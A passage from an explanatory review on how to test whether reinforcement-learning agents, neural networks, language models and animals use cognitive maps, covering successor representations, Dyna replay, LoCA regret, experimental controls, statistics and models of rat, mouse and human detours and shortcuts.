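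Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, offer a way round this. Their agent stores a similar table under a fixed default policy, such as a random walk, and pays a small penalty for behaving differently from that default. The penalty turns the search for the best actions into a linear calculation:

$$\exp(v^{*})=M\,P\,\exp(r)$$

In this equation, $r$ holds the rewards at the possible end states, $P$ holds the probabilities of stepping into those end states from each of the other states, and $v^{*}$ holds the best achievable values after subtracting the penalties. The matrix $M$, which Piray and Daw call the default representation, measures how close the states are to each other under the default policy. $M$ does not depend on where the rewards are, so the agent can reuse it even when a new goal requires very different behaviour.

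This agent passed Piray and Daw's latent learning and policy revaluation tests with its old table. For the detour, it first had to add a correction for only the states whose exits had changed, which takes much less computation than recomputing the table. The approximation can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In one example, both actions in a state led to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The agent headed for this state even though another had a higher expected value, because it treated the outcome as something it could control.

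Piray and Daw point out that the same correction would also repair the ordinary successor table after a detour, but that this would not be enough because the training policy would be wrong for the new maze. This seems to conflict with the detour test by Russek and colleagues, in which the recomputed table succeeded. The difference probably comes from how Russek and colleagues trained their agent. It explored at random for 10,000 steps and then made only five rewarded runs, so its record of its own behaviour still included many moves in every direction.

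More training could cause trouble in a longer ring. Adding two rooms to the right-hand side makes the quickest way from C to G run back through S, so a well-trained agent learns to turn back whenever it starts in C. If the passage from B to G then closes, a table recomputed under that policy predicts that the agent will never reach G from A or C, so the agent has no reason to prefer the turn that would work.

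### Replay and Dyna

An agent can also propagate the effects of a change through replay. Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a family of agents, called Dyna, that do this. A Dyna agent learns from each real step and uses it to update a model. Between real steps, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict what would follow, and learns from the prediction as if it had really happened. Dyna-Q applies the Q-learning rule given above to both real and simulated steps.

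Sutton first showed that this speeds up ordinary learning. In a maze of 6 by 9 squares, an agent without replay learned only one more step of the route on each early trial. With 100 simulated steps for each real one, the agent generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip. (This was a version of Dyna that stores its policy separately from its values.)

With the learning rate set to 1 for simplicity, two replayed moves are enough for Dyna-Q to pass the detour test in the ring. After the agent has tried the blocked passage a few times, its best remaining entry at B is 0.81, for going back to A. Replaying the move from A to B lowers that move's entry from 0.9 to 0.729. Replaying the move from S to A then lowers its entry from 0.81 to 0.656, which is less than the 0.729 for going to C. The moves must be replayed in this order, because replaying the move from S to A first would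 change nothing. If the agent draws its replayed moves at random from the 12 possible ones, it will need 24 draws on average to replay both in order.

Dyna-Q needs far more replay in bigger mazes. Russek and colleagues gave it either 10 or 10,000 replayed samples after each change in their 100-square grids. It passed the latent learning, detour and policy revaluation tests with 10,000 samples but failed all three with 10. The agent's experience of the change was the same in both conditions, so only the amount of replay can explain the difference.

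They combined the two ideas in an algorithm called SR-Dyna, which uses replay to update a successor table. The table, $H$, records expected future pairs of state and action instead of states alone. For each replayed step, the agent applies

$$H(sa,:)\leftarrow H(sa,:)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{sa}+\gamma H(s'a^{*},:)-H(sa,:)\right]$$

where $a^{*}$ is the action in $s'$ that looks best under the current rewards. Because the rule uses the best action and not the one the agent took at the time, replay also corrects the outdated policy in the table. With 10,000 samples, SR-Dyna passed all three tests. With 10, it still passed latent learning, since the old table was good enough for a new reward, but it failed the other two.

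Replay can also do harm when the memories are out of date. An agent that keeps replaying an old memory of moving from B to G will keep relearning that the way is open. Russek and colleagues made recent memories more likely to be replayed. In the test used by *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), the agent gets no signal that the task has changed, so it cannot simply discard everything it learned before the change. The test also freezes the agent's weights and replay memory during evaluation, so the agent cannot adapt while it is being scored.

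### Sutton's blocking and shortcut mazes

Sutton also tested how Dyna agents adapt when a maze changes during training. In the blocking maze, the agents had 1,000 time steps to learn a short path to the goal. Sutton then blocked that path and opened a longer one. He compared three agents, each with ten simulated steps per real step: the version with a separate policy, ordinary Dyna-Q, and Dyna-Q+, which gets a bonus for trying actions it has not tried recently.

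All three agents found the short path. After the change, the agent with the separate policy earned almost no reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. Both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps.

In this task, unlike the detour test in the ring, the longer path was closed during training, so no agent could have planned a route along it on the first trial. The 800 steps include the time the agents took to discover that the old path was shut, find the new opening, and learn the way through it. The result shows that the Dyna-Q agents could recover from a change, but not that they could choose a known alternative at once.

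In the shortcut maze, the agents first spent 3,000 steps learning a long path. Sutton then opened a shorter path and left the old one open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Ordinary Dyna-Q kept getting its reward by the old route, so nothing prompted it to look elsewhere. More replay would not have helped, because its model did not include the new opening and replay would still have favored the old route.

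Dyna-Q+ keeps a count $n(s,a)$ of the time steps since it last tried action $a$ in state $s$. It adds a bonus to the reward in the learning rule, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\epsilon\sqrt{n(s,a)}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Replay spreads these bonuses back through the maze, so the agent can plan a long trip to a place it has neglected. In the ring, an agent that always goes to A leaves the four moves of the right-hand route untried. If each has a bonus $b$, they add $b(1+0.9+0.81+0.729)$, or about $3.44b$, to the value of going right at S. This has to make up a gap of 0.081 between the values of the two routes. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, the right-hand route has the higher estimated value after roughly 600 steps, allowing for the small bonuses on the left.

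If the agent can see the open door when it gets to C, that one trip is enough. In Sutton's maze, the agent had to try the move to find out whether the way was open. Sutton therefore also let Dyna-Q+ simulate moves it had never made, which it initially assumed earned no reward and left the agent where it was. Otherwise, replay could not have passed on the bonus for trying them.

Before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than it could have because it kept exploring other routes. Sutton notes that Dyna-Q+ will eventually do worse than ordinary Dyna-Q in a maze that never changes. He suggests that a further learning process could adjust $\epsilon$ to how often the world changes.

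### Not knowing about a change and not using the knowledge

Dyna-Q with 10 replayed samples and Dyna-Q in the shortcut maze both keep to an outdated route, but for different reasons. The first agent has met the barrier and stored what happened, but its values at the start do not reflect this. The second has never met the new opening. More replay alone would fix only the first failure. Showing the second agent the opening would fix its failure only if it then did enough replay or planning to use the opening.

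van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test that removes exploration from the problem. Their maze is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a goal at each end. The agent first learns that one goal is worth 4 and the other 2. The experimenters then lower the better goal to 1 and start the agent only in a small area around it. A one-way passage keeps the agent from leaving, so it learns about the new reward without seeing the rest of the maze. Finally, they start it near the middle and check whether it goes to the other goal.

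They score the agent by how much further training it needs before it goes to the right goal every time. If $f_i$ is the fraction of runs that end at the right goal in the $i$-th evaluation, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations, the score is

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

Regret is zero if the agent chooses correctly from the first evaluation onwards. van Seijen and colleagues reported these averages over ten runs, in thousands of training steps:

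| Method | Regret after a local change |
|---|---|
| Single-step model with full value iteration | 0 |
| The same model, learning ten times more slowly | 0 |
| The same model, updating only the current state's value at each step | 1.72 |
| Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that updates several recent states at once | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 39.52 |

The slow learner scored zero because it had enough time to learn an accurate model before the test. The agent in the third row also had an accurate model but failed the first evaluation because it planned too little. An experimenter who looked only at its behaviour might have concluded that it had no model.

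A model can also store information in a form that is hard to reuse. Van Seijen and colleagues tested models that predict the state several steps ahead and the total reward collected on the way, assuming the agent behaves as usual. With another simple planning method, regret rose from 1.68 for one-step predictions to 24.87 for two steps and 34.77 for five. A five-step prediction made outside the revisited area can still include the old reward, much as a successor table's row for A still includes visits through a closed passage. Longer predictions had made ordinary learning faster, so good training performance did not indicate how well these agents would adapt.

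*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) accepts the distinction between zero and non-zero regret but questions what the size of a non-zero score means. Better exploration or better state representations can also reduce the retraining an agent needs, even if it has no model. In environments with random outcomes, even an agent that adapts well may not reach zero regret. The scores of 1.72 and 14.92 therefore show that both agents failed at first, but they are a poor measure of how close either came to planning.

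### The algorithms compared

The table assumes that the agent has explored the whole maze beforehand, learns about the change only at the place where it happened, and makes its probe-trial choice at least two moves away from that place. The results for latent learning, the detour and policy revaluation come from Russek and colleagues' simulations and analysis, except those for linear reinforcement learning, which come from Piray and Daw. The shortcut results follow from the update rules. If the experimenter does not show the agent the new door, none of these algorithms can plan to use it, and the agent has to find it by exploring, as Dyna-Q+ did.

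| Algorithm | Latent learning | Detour | Shortcut | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What the agent experiences of the change* | *Starts at the new reward and collects it* | *Starts beside the barrier and tries the blocked move* | *Starts beside the new door and goes through* | *Starts at a new, larger reward and collects it* |
| Temporal difference values, with one step of look-ahead | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
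| Successor representation learned by temporal differences | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Successor representation recomputed from single steps | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless the old policy misleads it | Fail |
| Linear reinforcement learning | Pass | Pass, after correcting its table | Pass, after correcting its table | Pass |
| Dyna-Q, 10 replayed samples | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dyna-Q, 10,000 replayed samples | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
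| SR-Dyna, 10 replayed samples | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| SR-Dyna, 10,000 replayed samples | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Value iteration on a single-step model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

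## How is such a test run on a trained agent, and what must be controlled?

The algorithms in the table above are easy to judge because we know what each one stores. A trained neural network is harder to judge because it stores what it has learned in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, and we can't simply read from them whether they contain a map. The experimenter has to infer this from the agent's choices, which means ruling out other reasons for choosing correctly.

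### The procedure

The same seven steps work for all three tests:

1. Choose a goal and a maze with at least two routes, laid out so that an agent repeating its old movements will go the wrong way.
2. Train the agent to reach the goal (for a detour or shortcut test), or let it explore without one (for latent learning).
3. Check that it has learned enough for the test to be fair.
4. Change one thing by adding a goal, a barrier or an opening.
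5. Let the agent find out about the change only at the place where it happened.
6. Run the probe trial: return the agent to the start and record its first choice.
7. Repeat the test in other mazes, and with control agents that lack one thing the test agent had.

The check in step 3 matters because a failed probe trial means little if the agent never learned the maze. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* assesses adaptivity only in agents that perform near-optimally on the original task. It also suggests training the agent throughout the changed environment afterwards. If the agent still does badly, it may be unable to do the new task, or its learning rate may have shrunk too far to learn it. In a detour test, the experimenter should also start the agent partway along the second route to check that it can follow the route from there.

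Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested agents in grid mazes that each held 20 objects. The agents practised going to 15 of the objects and often passed the other five, but were never sent to them. In the test, they had to go to one of those five. As a control, they also had to reach the 15 practised objects from new starting points, which showed whether they could navigate the maze at all.

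Some agents can answer questions about what they have stored. *MAP* (2026) asks an agent where the apple is, what happens when it opens the fridge, whether there is a knife in the bedroom, and which container it should visit first. The agent has to answer from its stored map without exploring further, and the correct answers come from the simulator's records. Right answers show that the agent has the information, but the agent may not use that information when it moves.

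In step 5, moving the agent to the barrier and back can disturb it, especially if it tracks its position from its own movements. A sham trial tests for this. The experimenter moves the agent to the same place, leaves the passage open, and returns the agent to the start. It should then take its usual route.

The experimenter can also let the agent discover the change itself. A shortcut test then also measures exploration, as it did for Dyna-Q in Sutton's maze. This is less of a problem in a detour test, because the agent will run into the barrier on its usual route, and the experimenter can score its next choice at the fork.

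A language model can learn about the change from a written description. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) describe to the model six rooms reached from a lobby, with 10 dollars in room 5 and 50 in room 6. In one version, they then tell the model that it has been dropped in room 3, where the door now leads to room 6, and in room 4, where the door now leads to room 5. They ask which room it should choose from the lobby. The update gives only the two local changes, so the model has to work out how they affect its choice in the lobby.

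### Where the agent keeps its memory

Agents can store what they learn about a maze in several places, and the storage location affects how they can learn about a change and how an experimenter can remove the memory for comparison.

| Place of storage | How the agent learns about the change | How to make a control without the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training at the changed place | Train another agent in the same way, but without this maze |
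| Recurrent state (numbers that a network carries from one step to the next) | A visit to the changed place | Reset the state to zero |
| Context (text or past observations that a model receives with each request) | A visit or a written description | Delete the record of exploration |
| External notes, such as a file or a graph | An update to the notes | Supply blank notes |

Testing the agent in a new maze can show which kind of memory it relies on. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated houses while sensing only their own movements. An agent trained in just one house reached its goals there every time but never in a new house, because it had memorised routes in its weights. Agents trained in many houses could also navigate new ones, but they failed almost completely without their recurrent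 state.

An agent that remembers only through its weights cannot learn about a barrier while those weights are frozen. The experimenter therefore has to leave learning on during the visit to the barrier and turn it off for the probe trial, as van Seijen and colleagues do. An agent with a recurrent state or a context can still pick up new information during the probe trial with its weights frozen, so its first choice is better evidence than the whole run. The experimenter should also report how much replay or planning the agent did between the visit and the probe trial, since replay alone can turn a fail into a pass.

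When an agent keeps external notes, it may fail because of their format. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking on Maps*, had language model agents explore grid maps of city blocks, seeing only their immediate surroundings, and then answer questions about directions, distances and routes. They separately varied the exploration strategy, the memory format and the prompt. The exploration strategy had little effect on accuracy, but storing the memory as a sequence or a graph made the agents much better at planning routes.

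The goal can be a reward, a picture or an instruction. If it is a reward, the agent usually has to collect it once before the probe trial. An agent that follows instructions can be given a new goal immediately, but it must already understand the instruction. Lampinen and colleagues therefore held out different objects in different mazes, so an agent could learn what "go to the red sphere" meant in one maze and have to find the sphere for the first time in another.

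### Passing without a map

If the agent can see the goal from the fork, it can simply walk towards it, as Tolman's rats may have walked towards the lamp. Hiding or moving the goal prevents this. A sense of direction is harder to remove, particularly when the instruction gives the goal's coordinates. One solution is to include mazes where the correct route first leads away from the goal, because an agent that always heads for the goal will get these wrong.

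Wijmans and colleagues gave their agents the goal as coordinates, so they compared the agents with a simple rule that heads straight for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follows it until the way is clear. The researchers also supplied the direction to turn at each wall. The rule always reached the goal, but it scored 46 out of 100 for path efficiency, compared with 62.9 for the trained agents. The agents were therefore using a better strategy than this rule, although that alone does not show that they had stored the layout.

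### Practice, search and novelty

Practice on many changing mazes can teach an agent a general way to get around obstacles. The agents in the simulated houses, for example, learned to follow walls, which also works in houses they have never seen. To separate general skill from knowledge of a particular maze, the experimenter can test the same agent in the same maze without pre-exposure. Another control agent, like Sutherland and Linggard's naive rats, explores a different maze first, to check whether any recent exploration improves performance. If this agent does worse than the one without pre-exposure, it may be using a map of the other maze.

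In a detour test with only two routes, an agent can pass by switching routes whenever it hits something. To check for this, the experimenter blocks a side passage off the usual route and lets the agent run into the barrier. An agent that understands the layout should keep to its usual route, while one that switches after any failure will change course.

Better search can look like better memory because an agent that explores efficiently will find the goal quickly even if it remembers nothing. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, therefore divided the time an agent took to find the goal the first time by its average time on later visits in the same episode. An agent that takes 300 steps at first and then 100 has a ratio of 3, which suggests that it remembered something. An agent that takes 100 steps each time has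 a ratio of 1. It is just as fast on later visits, but its speed may come entirely from good search. (The ratio is informative only if the goal's location is new. An agent that learned it during training would also score about 1.)

When Dhiman and colleagues increased the number of training mazes from 10 to 100, their agents earned more reward in mazes they had never seen. The ratio showed no evidence that the agents remembered the layout, and the researchers suggest that the agents had learned a general exploration strategy.

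A new door may attract an agent just because it is new, especially if the agent, like Dyna-Q+, gets a bonus for exploring. The control is a door that looks the same but leads to a dead end or a longer route. The agent should see where each door leads before the probe trial. A goal-directed agent should then use only the helpful door.

The same problem can arise in text. In a shortcut prompt by Momennejad and colleagues, a new door in the lobby leads to room 7, which leads directly to the room with the most money. In one of their detour prompts, the old route is blocked and the correct choice is again the newly added room 7. A model that always chose the newly added room would answer both correctly. A matching prompt in which room 7 led to the smaller sum would detect this strategy.

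Agents can also be drawn to objects that have no use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed a useless key on one of two equally short paths, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The same grid without the key controlled for any preference the agent already had for one side.

Such preferences are common. In a simple square maze, Dhiman and colleagues' agents tended to set off in whichever direction they were facing. Experimenters can control for this by mirroring and rotating every maze. The key experiment included mirrored and rotated versions of its other grids, as well as versions with the start and goal swapped, and there were no significant differences in performance.

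### Changing only the memory

The most direct control keeps the agent and the maze the same and changes only what the agent remembers. Wijmans and colleagues let one agent walk to a target, then copied its final recurrent state into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories. They sent the second agent from the same start to the same target. For comparison, they gave other agents either an empty memory or one from an untrained network moved along the same path.

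The untrained network was a useful control because any recurrent network retains some trace of its inputs, whether or not it has learned to build a map. The untrained network's memory helped the second agent no more than an empty memory did, while the trained agent's memory raised path efficiency by 13 points over both. The trained agent's memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel in the opposite direction, so it contained more than a record of which moves to repeat.

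Scrambling a memory is a less clean control than erasing it, because the scrambled memory can mislead the agent. In *Phasor Agents*, Trappe (2026) tested agents made of coupled oscillators, which store what they learn partly in the relative timing of their rhythms. The agents practised in one part of a maze and used replay between episodes. When Trappe scrambled the timing during replay, the agents reached the goal in only 8.8% of tests from the unpractised part, compared with 54.1% for agents that did no replay, so the scrambled memory had misled them. Comparing only intact and scrambled memories would therefore have overstated the benefit of the intact memory.

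Trappe also included agents that sat idle for as long as the others replayed, and, in a latent learning test, agents that replayed random states using the same amount of computation. These controls separate the effect of the replay's content from the effects of extra time and computation. Lampinen and colleagues used a similar control when they gave their models records of past episodes. Irrelevant episodes did little to improve latent learning, so the benefit of relevant ones did not come merely from the additional input.

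### What to measure

The agent's first choice at the fork is the simplest measure and usually the best, provided the experimenter has set how far into a passage the agent must go for a choice to count.

Path length shows how well the agent carried out the rest of the route. A simple measure is the length of its path divided by that of the shortest path. But if this leaves out failed runs, an agent that fails in every hard maze can appear efficient. Wijmans and colleagues therefore used success weighted by path length, or SPL:

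$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path taken. An agent that reaches the goal in 16 steps when the shortest path takes 10 scores 0.625 for that run. The scores of 46 and 62.9 above are averages of these run scores, multiplied by 100. After a detour or shortcut change, $\ell_i$ must be the length of the shortest path in the changed maze.

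Success within a step limit is easy to count, but the result depends on the limit. The experiment with the useless key generally set the limit at 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest path in its ordinary grids. In the seven-room ring from the previous section, the shortest detour takes four moves, so the same rule would allow six. An agent that went to A, turned back and took the right-hand route would arrive in six moves and pass, despite its wrong first choice. A limit can also be too strict. With 500 steps per trial, the simulated agents of Menezes and colleagues never mastered a doorless version of Tolman's 14-unit maze, whether or not they had explored it beforehand.

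Average reward can rank agents in the wrong order. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* reports that, in a version of van Seijen and colleagues' two-goal maze, a model-free agent earned more after the change than two model-based agents, although none of the three had adapted. The model-free agent kept going to the old goal, which still gave a small reward, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

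Trials saved is the number of trials an agent without pre-exposure needs to learn the task, minus the number a pre-exposed agent needs. Blodgett measured something close to this in rats. Savings show that earlier experience helped, but not that the agent has a map. Q-learning stores no map, yet in the same maze its regret was 68.25 thousand training steps when it started from nothing and 39.52 thousand after earlier training, a saving of over 40%. An experimenter who uses savings as evidence of planning should therefore include a model-free agent for comparison.

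### An example with 40 mazes

Suppose an agent with a recurrent memory explores each of 40 new mazes for 500 steps without reward. The experimenter then names a goal, returns the agent to the start, and records whether it takes the shorter of two passages. It chooses correctly in 29 mazes. If it had been guessing, the probability of doing at least this well would have been

$$P(X\geq 29)=\sum_{k=29}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40}\approx 0.003$$

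So the agent probably did not choose at random, but it may not have used anything it learned while exploring. It could have headed in the direction of the goal, used the fact that shorter passages tend to look different, or favoured the left in mazes where the left happened to be correct more often.

The experimenter therefore resets the agent's memory and tests it in the same 40 mazes without the 500 steps of exploration. It now chooses correctly in 22. The agent has the same weights, receives the same goals and sees the same passages, so any general skill or bias should help it as much as before. Exploration accounts for the difference between 29 and 22. If the agent had also scored 29 without exploration, the comparison with chance would still give p = 0.003, but there would be no evidence of latent learning.

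Without pre-exposure, the agent's score of 22 out of 40 is compatible with guessing (one-sided p ≈ 0.32). Comparing each score with chance doesn't show that pre-exposure helps, because one score can differ significantly from chance and another not, even when the difference between them is small. Fisher's exact test compares the two scores directly and gives a one-sided p of about 0.08. This is suggestive, but the experimenter would need about 100 mazes per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 0.05 level.

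Using the same mazes in both conditions allows a more sensitive comparison. The experimenter counts only the mazes in which the agent was right in one condition and wrong in the other, because the rest give no evidence about the effect of exploration. If the agent was right only with pre-exposure in nine mazes and only without it in two, the one-sided p is about 0.03. Counts of 14 and 7 would give the same totals correct in each condition, but p would be about 0.09. The experimenter should therefore record the result for every maze and choose the test in advance.

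All these choices come from one trained network. Another network, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, might behave differently, and testing the first network in more mazes would not reveal this. To draw conclusions about the training method rather than just this one network, the experimenter has to train several networks and compare their scores.

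## How well do models of animal navigation reproduce detours and shortcuts?

Several models of animal navigation can get round barriers and take new shortcuts. Some do so more reliably than animals, which often keep to an old route after the layout has changed. Researchers know exactly what a model stores. To find out whether animals store the same information, they compare the model's paths with those of rats, mice and people.

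### Spreading activity back from the goal

In 1935 Edwin Guthrie objected that Tolman's cognitive maps included no rule for action, so a rat might know the whole maze and still have no reason to move. Reid and Staddon (1998), in *A Dynamic Route Finder for the Cognitive Map*, showed that a simple diffusion process could supply such a rule, and their model reproduced shortcuts and learning about barriers.

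Horatiu Voicu and Nestor Schmajuk used a similar idea in a neural network model of latent learning, shortcuts and detours. *Exploration and Navigation Using Hierarchical Cognitive Maps* gives the equations for a model of this kind. It stores a connection $V_{i,j}$ for every pair of places, which is 1 if the agent can get from one to the other and 0 if it cannot. To plan a route, the model activates the place that contains the goal. Activity then spreads through the stored connections:

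$$p_j=\eta\sum_i V_{i,j}\,p_i$$

Here $p_j$ is the activity at place $j$, and $\eta$ is a constant. If $\eta$ is less than 1, activity gets weaker with each step away from the goal. The activity stops spreading when it reaches the agent's place or after a set number of steps. The agent can then navigate by moving to whichever neighbouring place is most active.

In the seven-room ring (S–A–B–G–E–D–C–S), suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and the activity at G stays at 1. After three steps, activity reaches S, where the agent is. Room A then has activity 0.25 and room C 0.125, so the agent goes to A. If the agent finds the passage from B to G shut, it sets that connection to 0. Activity then reaches S only through E, D and C, so the agent goes to C. A new door from C to G adds a connection, which also makes C more active than A.

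The model can learn its connections without any reward, so it passes a latent learning test as soon as it has a goal. Its goal can also be a place the agent has not yet visited, so the same mechanism can drive exploration.

*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* assigns each place to a simulated column of brain cells and lets activity spread between the columns. The model reproduced rodent behaviour that earlier researchers had attributed to sudden insight into a maze's structure. Such behaviour therefore requires stored connections and a way to search them, but the search can consist of many small local steps.

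In a graph model of this kind, activity spreads only along connections the agent already knows, so the model would not solve the sunburst maze without an added assumption that untried paths lead somewhere.

### Heading straight for the goal

*Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* (Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess, 2019) describes a model that combines a graph with a sense of direction. The model uses three kinds of cell found in rodent brains: place cells, which fire in a particular place; grid cells, which fire at many points in a regular pattern; and border cells, which fire near a wall or other boundary. The combined activity of many grid cells works like a pair of coordinates. The model can calculate the distance and direction to the goal from the grid-cell patterns for the agent's current location and the goal, even across ground the agent has never crossed.

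During exploration, the agent adds a new place to its graph whenever it is far enough from all the places already there. It stores the grid-cell pattern for each place and links places that it visits in succession. When it has a goal, it navigates as follows:

1. It calculates the direction of the goal and sets off in a straight line.
2. Near an obstacle, border cells suppress movement towards the wall, so the path bends away from it. The agent keeps recalculating the direction of the goal as it goes.
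3. If a wall lies squarely across its path, bending left or right does not help, and the agent gets stuck. The model then replays the shortest known path backwards from the goal, one place at a time, until it finds a place that the agent can head for without hitting the wall.
4. The agent goes to that place, follows the graph for a while so that it does not run back into the same wall, and then heads for the goal again.

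If the replay gets back to the agent without finding a usable place, the model deletes the link across the blocked gap.

Edvardsen and colleagues tested the agent from 64 starting points around a cluttered arena. It got home every time by bending away from walls, but most runs failed after they moved its nest deeper into a cave-like obstacle. All 64 runs succeeded once the agent could choose intermediate goals by replay. An agent that used only the graph found shorter routes than the combined agent in a thoroughly explored arena, but the combined agent did better after sparse exploration and was the only one to take new shortcuts.

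For the sunburst maze, Edvardsen and colleagues adjusted the model so that the agent gave up on any corridor that did not point towards the goal, then wandered at random and tried again from a different position. Most of its 64 runs ended in the correct corridor. Edvardsen and colleagues knew of the failed replications and wanted to see whether their model could do what Tolman had claimed for rats. Because it could, it is a poor description of what most rats do in that maze.

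The agent also passed a version of Tolman and Honzik's detour test. When it met the barrier, it removed the blocked link from its graph and took the shortest remaining route. This maze required only the graph, while the sunburst maze required only the direction of the goal and some random exploration, so success in one is little evidence of the ability needed for the other.

The model in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* also starts from the difference between two grid-cell patterns, but it adds noise and so generates several possible paths to the goal.

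### Rats and people in the Tartarus maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, compared algorithms with the recorded paths of nine rats and 18 people. The rats ran in the Tartarus maze, a square platform of 100 removable tiles, each 20 cm across. One tile, which looked like all the others, gave chocolate milk to a rat that waited there for five seconds. A black curtain along one side showed which way was which. The people explored a virtual copy of the maze for money, with fog on the floor so that they could see only the neighbouring tiles.

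Rats and people first learned to reach the goal with all the maze's tiles in place. The experimenters then removed tiles to leave gaps that blocked the direct route. They used 25 layouts, with ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each, and made the starting positions harder from trial to trial. Both species sometimes took a nearly optimal path on the first trial of a new layout. People reached the goal more often overall, although rats did better on three layouts. Rats and people also tended to visit the same parts of the maze (correlation 0.67).

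The three simulated agents started with the best policy for the open maze. The first used Q-learning. The second was a planner that recorded which neighbouring tiles were present and searched its map for the shortest route. The third used temporal-difference learning to build a successor representation, a table of expected future visits.

de Cothi and colleagues first made each agent follow the path that a rat or person had actually taken. At every step, they converted the agent's values into probabilities for the available moves and checked how probable the real move was. The successor representation gave the best account of 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. Q-learning fitted worst overall.

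They then let the agents choose their own moves, running each algorithm 100 times for every rat and person after training it on that individual's paths through the earlier layouts. They compared the agents' paths with the individual's by shape (how direct the paths were and which way they went) and by distance apart on the platform. The successor representation again matched both species best on both measures. But in the first five trials on a new layout, people's paths were closer to the planner's.

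The planner reached the goal more often than the other agents and, in early trials, more often than the rats and people. A model that performs the task better can therefore describe the animals' behavior less accurately.

The successor representation failed in the ring, where it could not cope with a barrier two moves away, but succeeded in the Tartarus maze, where the agents kept learning for up to ten trials as they walked through each new layout. They had not seen the gaps before the first trial, so even a perfect planner had to discover them. The experiment therefore measures how animals adapt to a new layout more than whether they can work out a detour from one local change.

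The result also depends on which agents de Cothi and colleagues compared. They left out replay because random replay would have made the agents' values vary from run to run. Their planner corrected its map immediately, so one that corrected it more slowly might have fitted better. All the agents also had exact information about their location and selected routes only by how quickly they led to the goal. The rats spent more time near the edge of the platform and may have preferred safer routes.

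### Running to an edge that is no longer there

Mice sometimes fail to take a shortcut even when nothing blocks it. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (Shamash, Lee and colleagues, 2023), mice explored a round platform for 20 minutes. A wall 50 cm long stood between a shelter and the area where the mice would later hear a frightening noise. The experimenters then removed the wall and played the noise. In 42% of escapes on the left side, the mice ran to where the end of the wall had been instead of straight to the shelter.

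Shamash and colleagues suspected that this depended on practice runs to the end of the wall during exploration. To interrupt these runs, they used light to stimulate part of the brain that controls movement. Whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line on its way to the left end of the wall, the light made it stop and turn. These mice still explored the whole platform, but only 13% of their later escapes went to the old edge.

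The stimulation had not simply taught the mice to avoid the edge. When the experimenters allowed two crossings before they began interrupting runs, 65% of escapes went to the edge. Interrupting runs from the edge to the shelter also made little difference, with 55% of escapes going to the edge.

In another group, the experimenters interrupted runs that started in the threat zone but allowed runs from beside it. These mice later ran to the edge from the threat zone in 63% of escapes, although they had never completed that run, so they were not just repeating a movement. Across the experiments, a mouse's position relative to the wall and shelter predicted whether it would head for the edge, but its distance from the starting points of its earlier runs did not.

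Shamash and colleagues simulated four of their experiments on a grid. The table shows what the mice and three of the algorithms did after the wall was removed. The gradual planner changes its map only after repeated observations.

| Conditions during exploration | Mice | Q-learning | Successor representation | Gradual planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and shelter | Old edge in 42% of escapes | Old edge | Old edge | Old edge |
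| Wall but no shelter | Straight to shelter | No escape | Old edge | Old edge in 93% |
| Wall and shelter, all direct runs to the edge interrupted | Mostly straight to shelter | Long way round in 98% | No escape in 70% | Long way round in 78% |
| Wall and shelter, only runs from the threat zone interrupted | Old edge in 63% | Long way round in 98% | Long way round in 90% | Long way round in 81% |

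A planner that updated its map at once also failed to match the mice. It ran straight to the shelter in 94% of runs in the first experiment, because its map no longer included the wall.

The agent that came closest gradually learned the values of moves between large regions, such as from the threat area to the edge of the wall, so practice from one spot also helped at nearby spots. It made practice runs and learned values from the actions it actually took, so interrupted runs did not earn a high value. When it had no valuable action stored, a second system took over and sent it straight to the shelter.

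This agent qualitatively matched the results of all four experiments, but Shamash and colleagues chose its features after seeing where simpler agents had failed. They also assumed that the second system would take over in the two experiments where the first often failed to escape. That second system might be a planner, or just an instinct to run towards a shelter the mouse has recently visited. Mice needed only one or two practice runs, whereas the Q-learning and successor agents needed tens.

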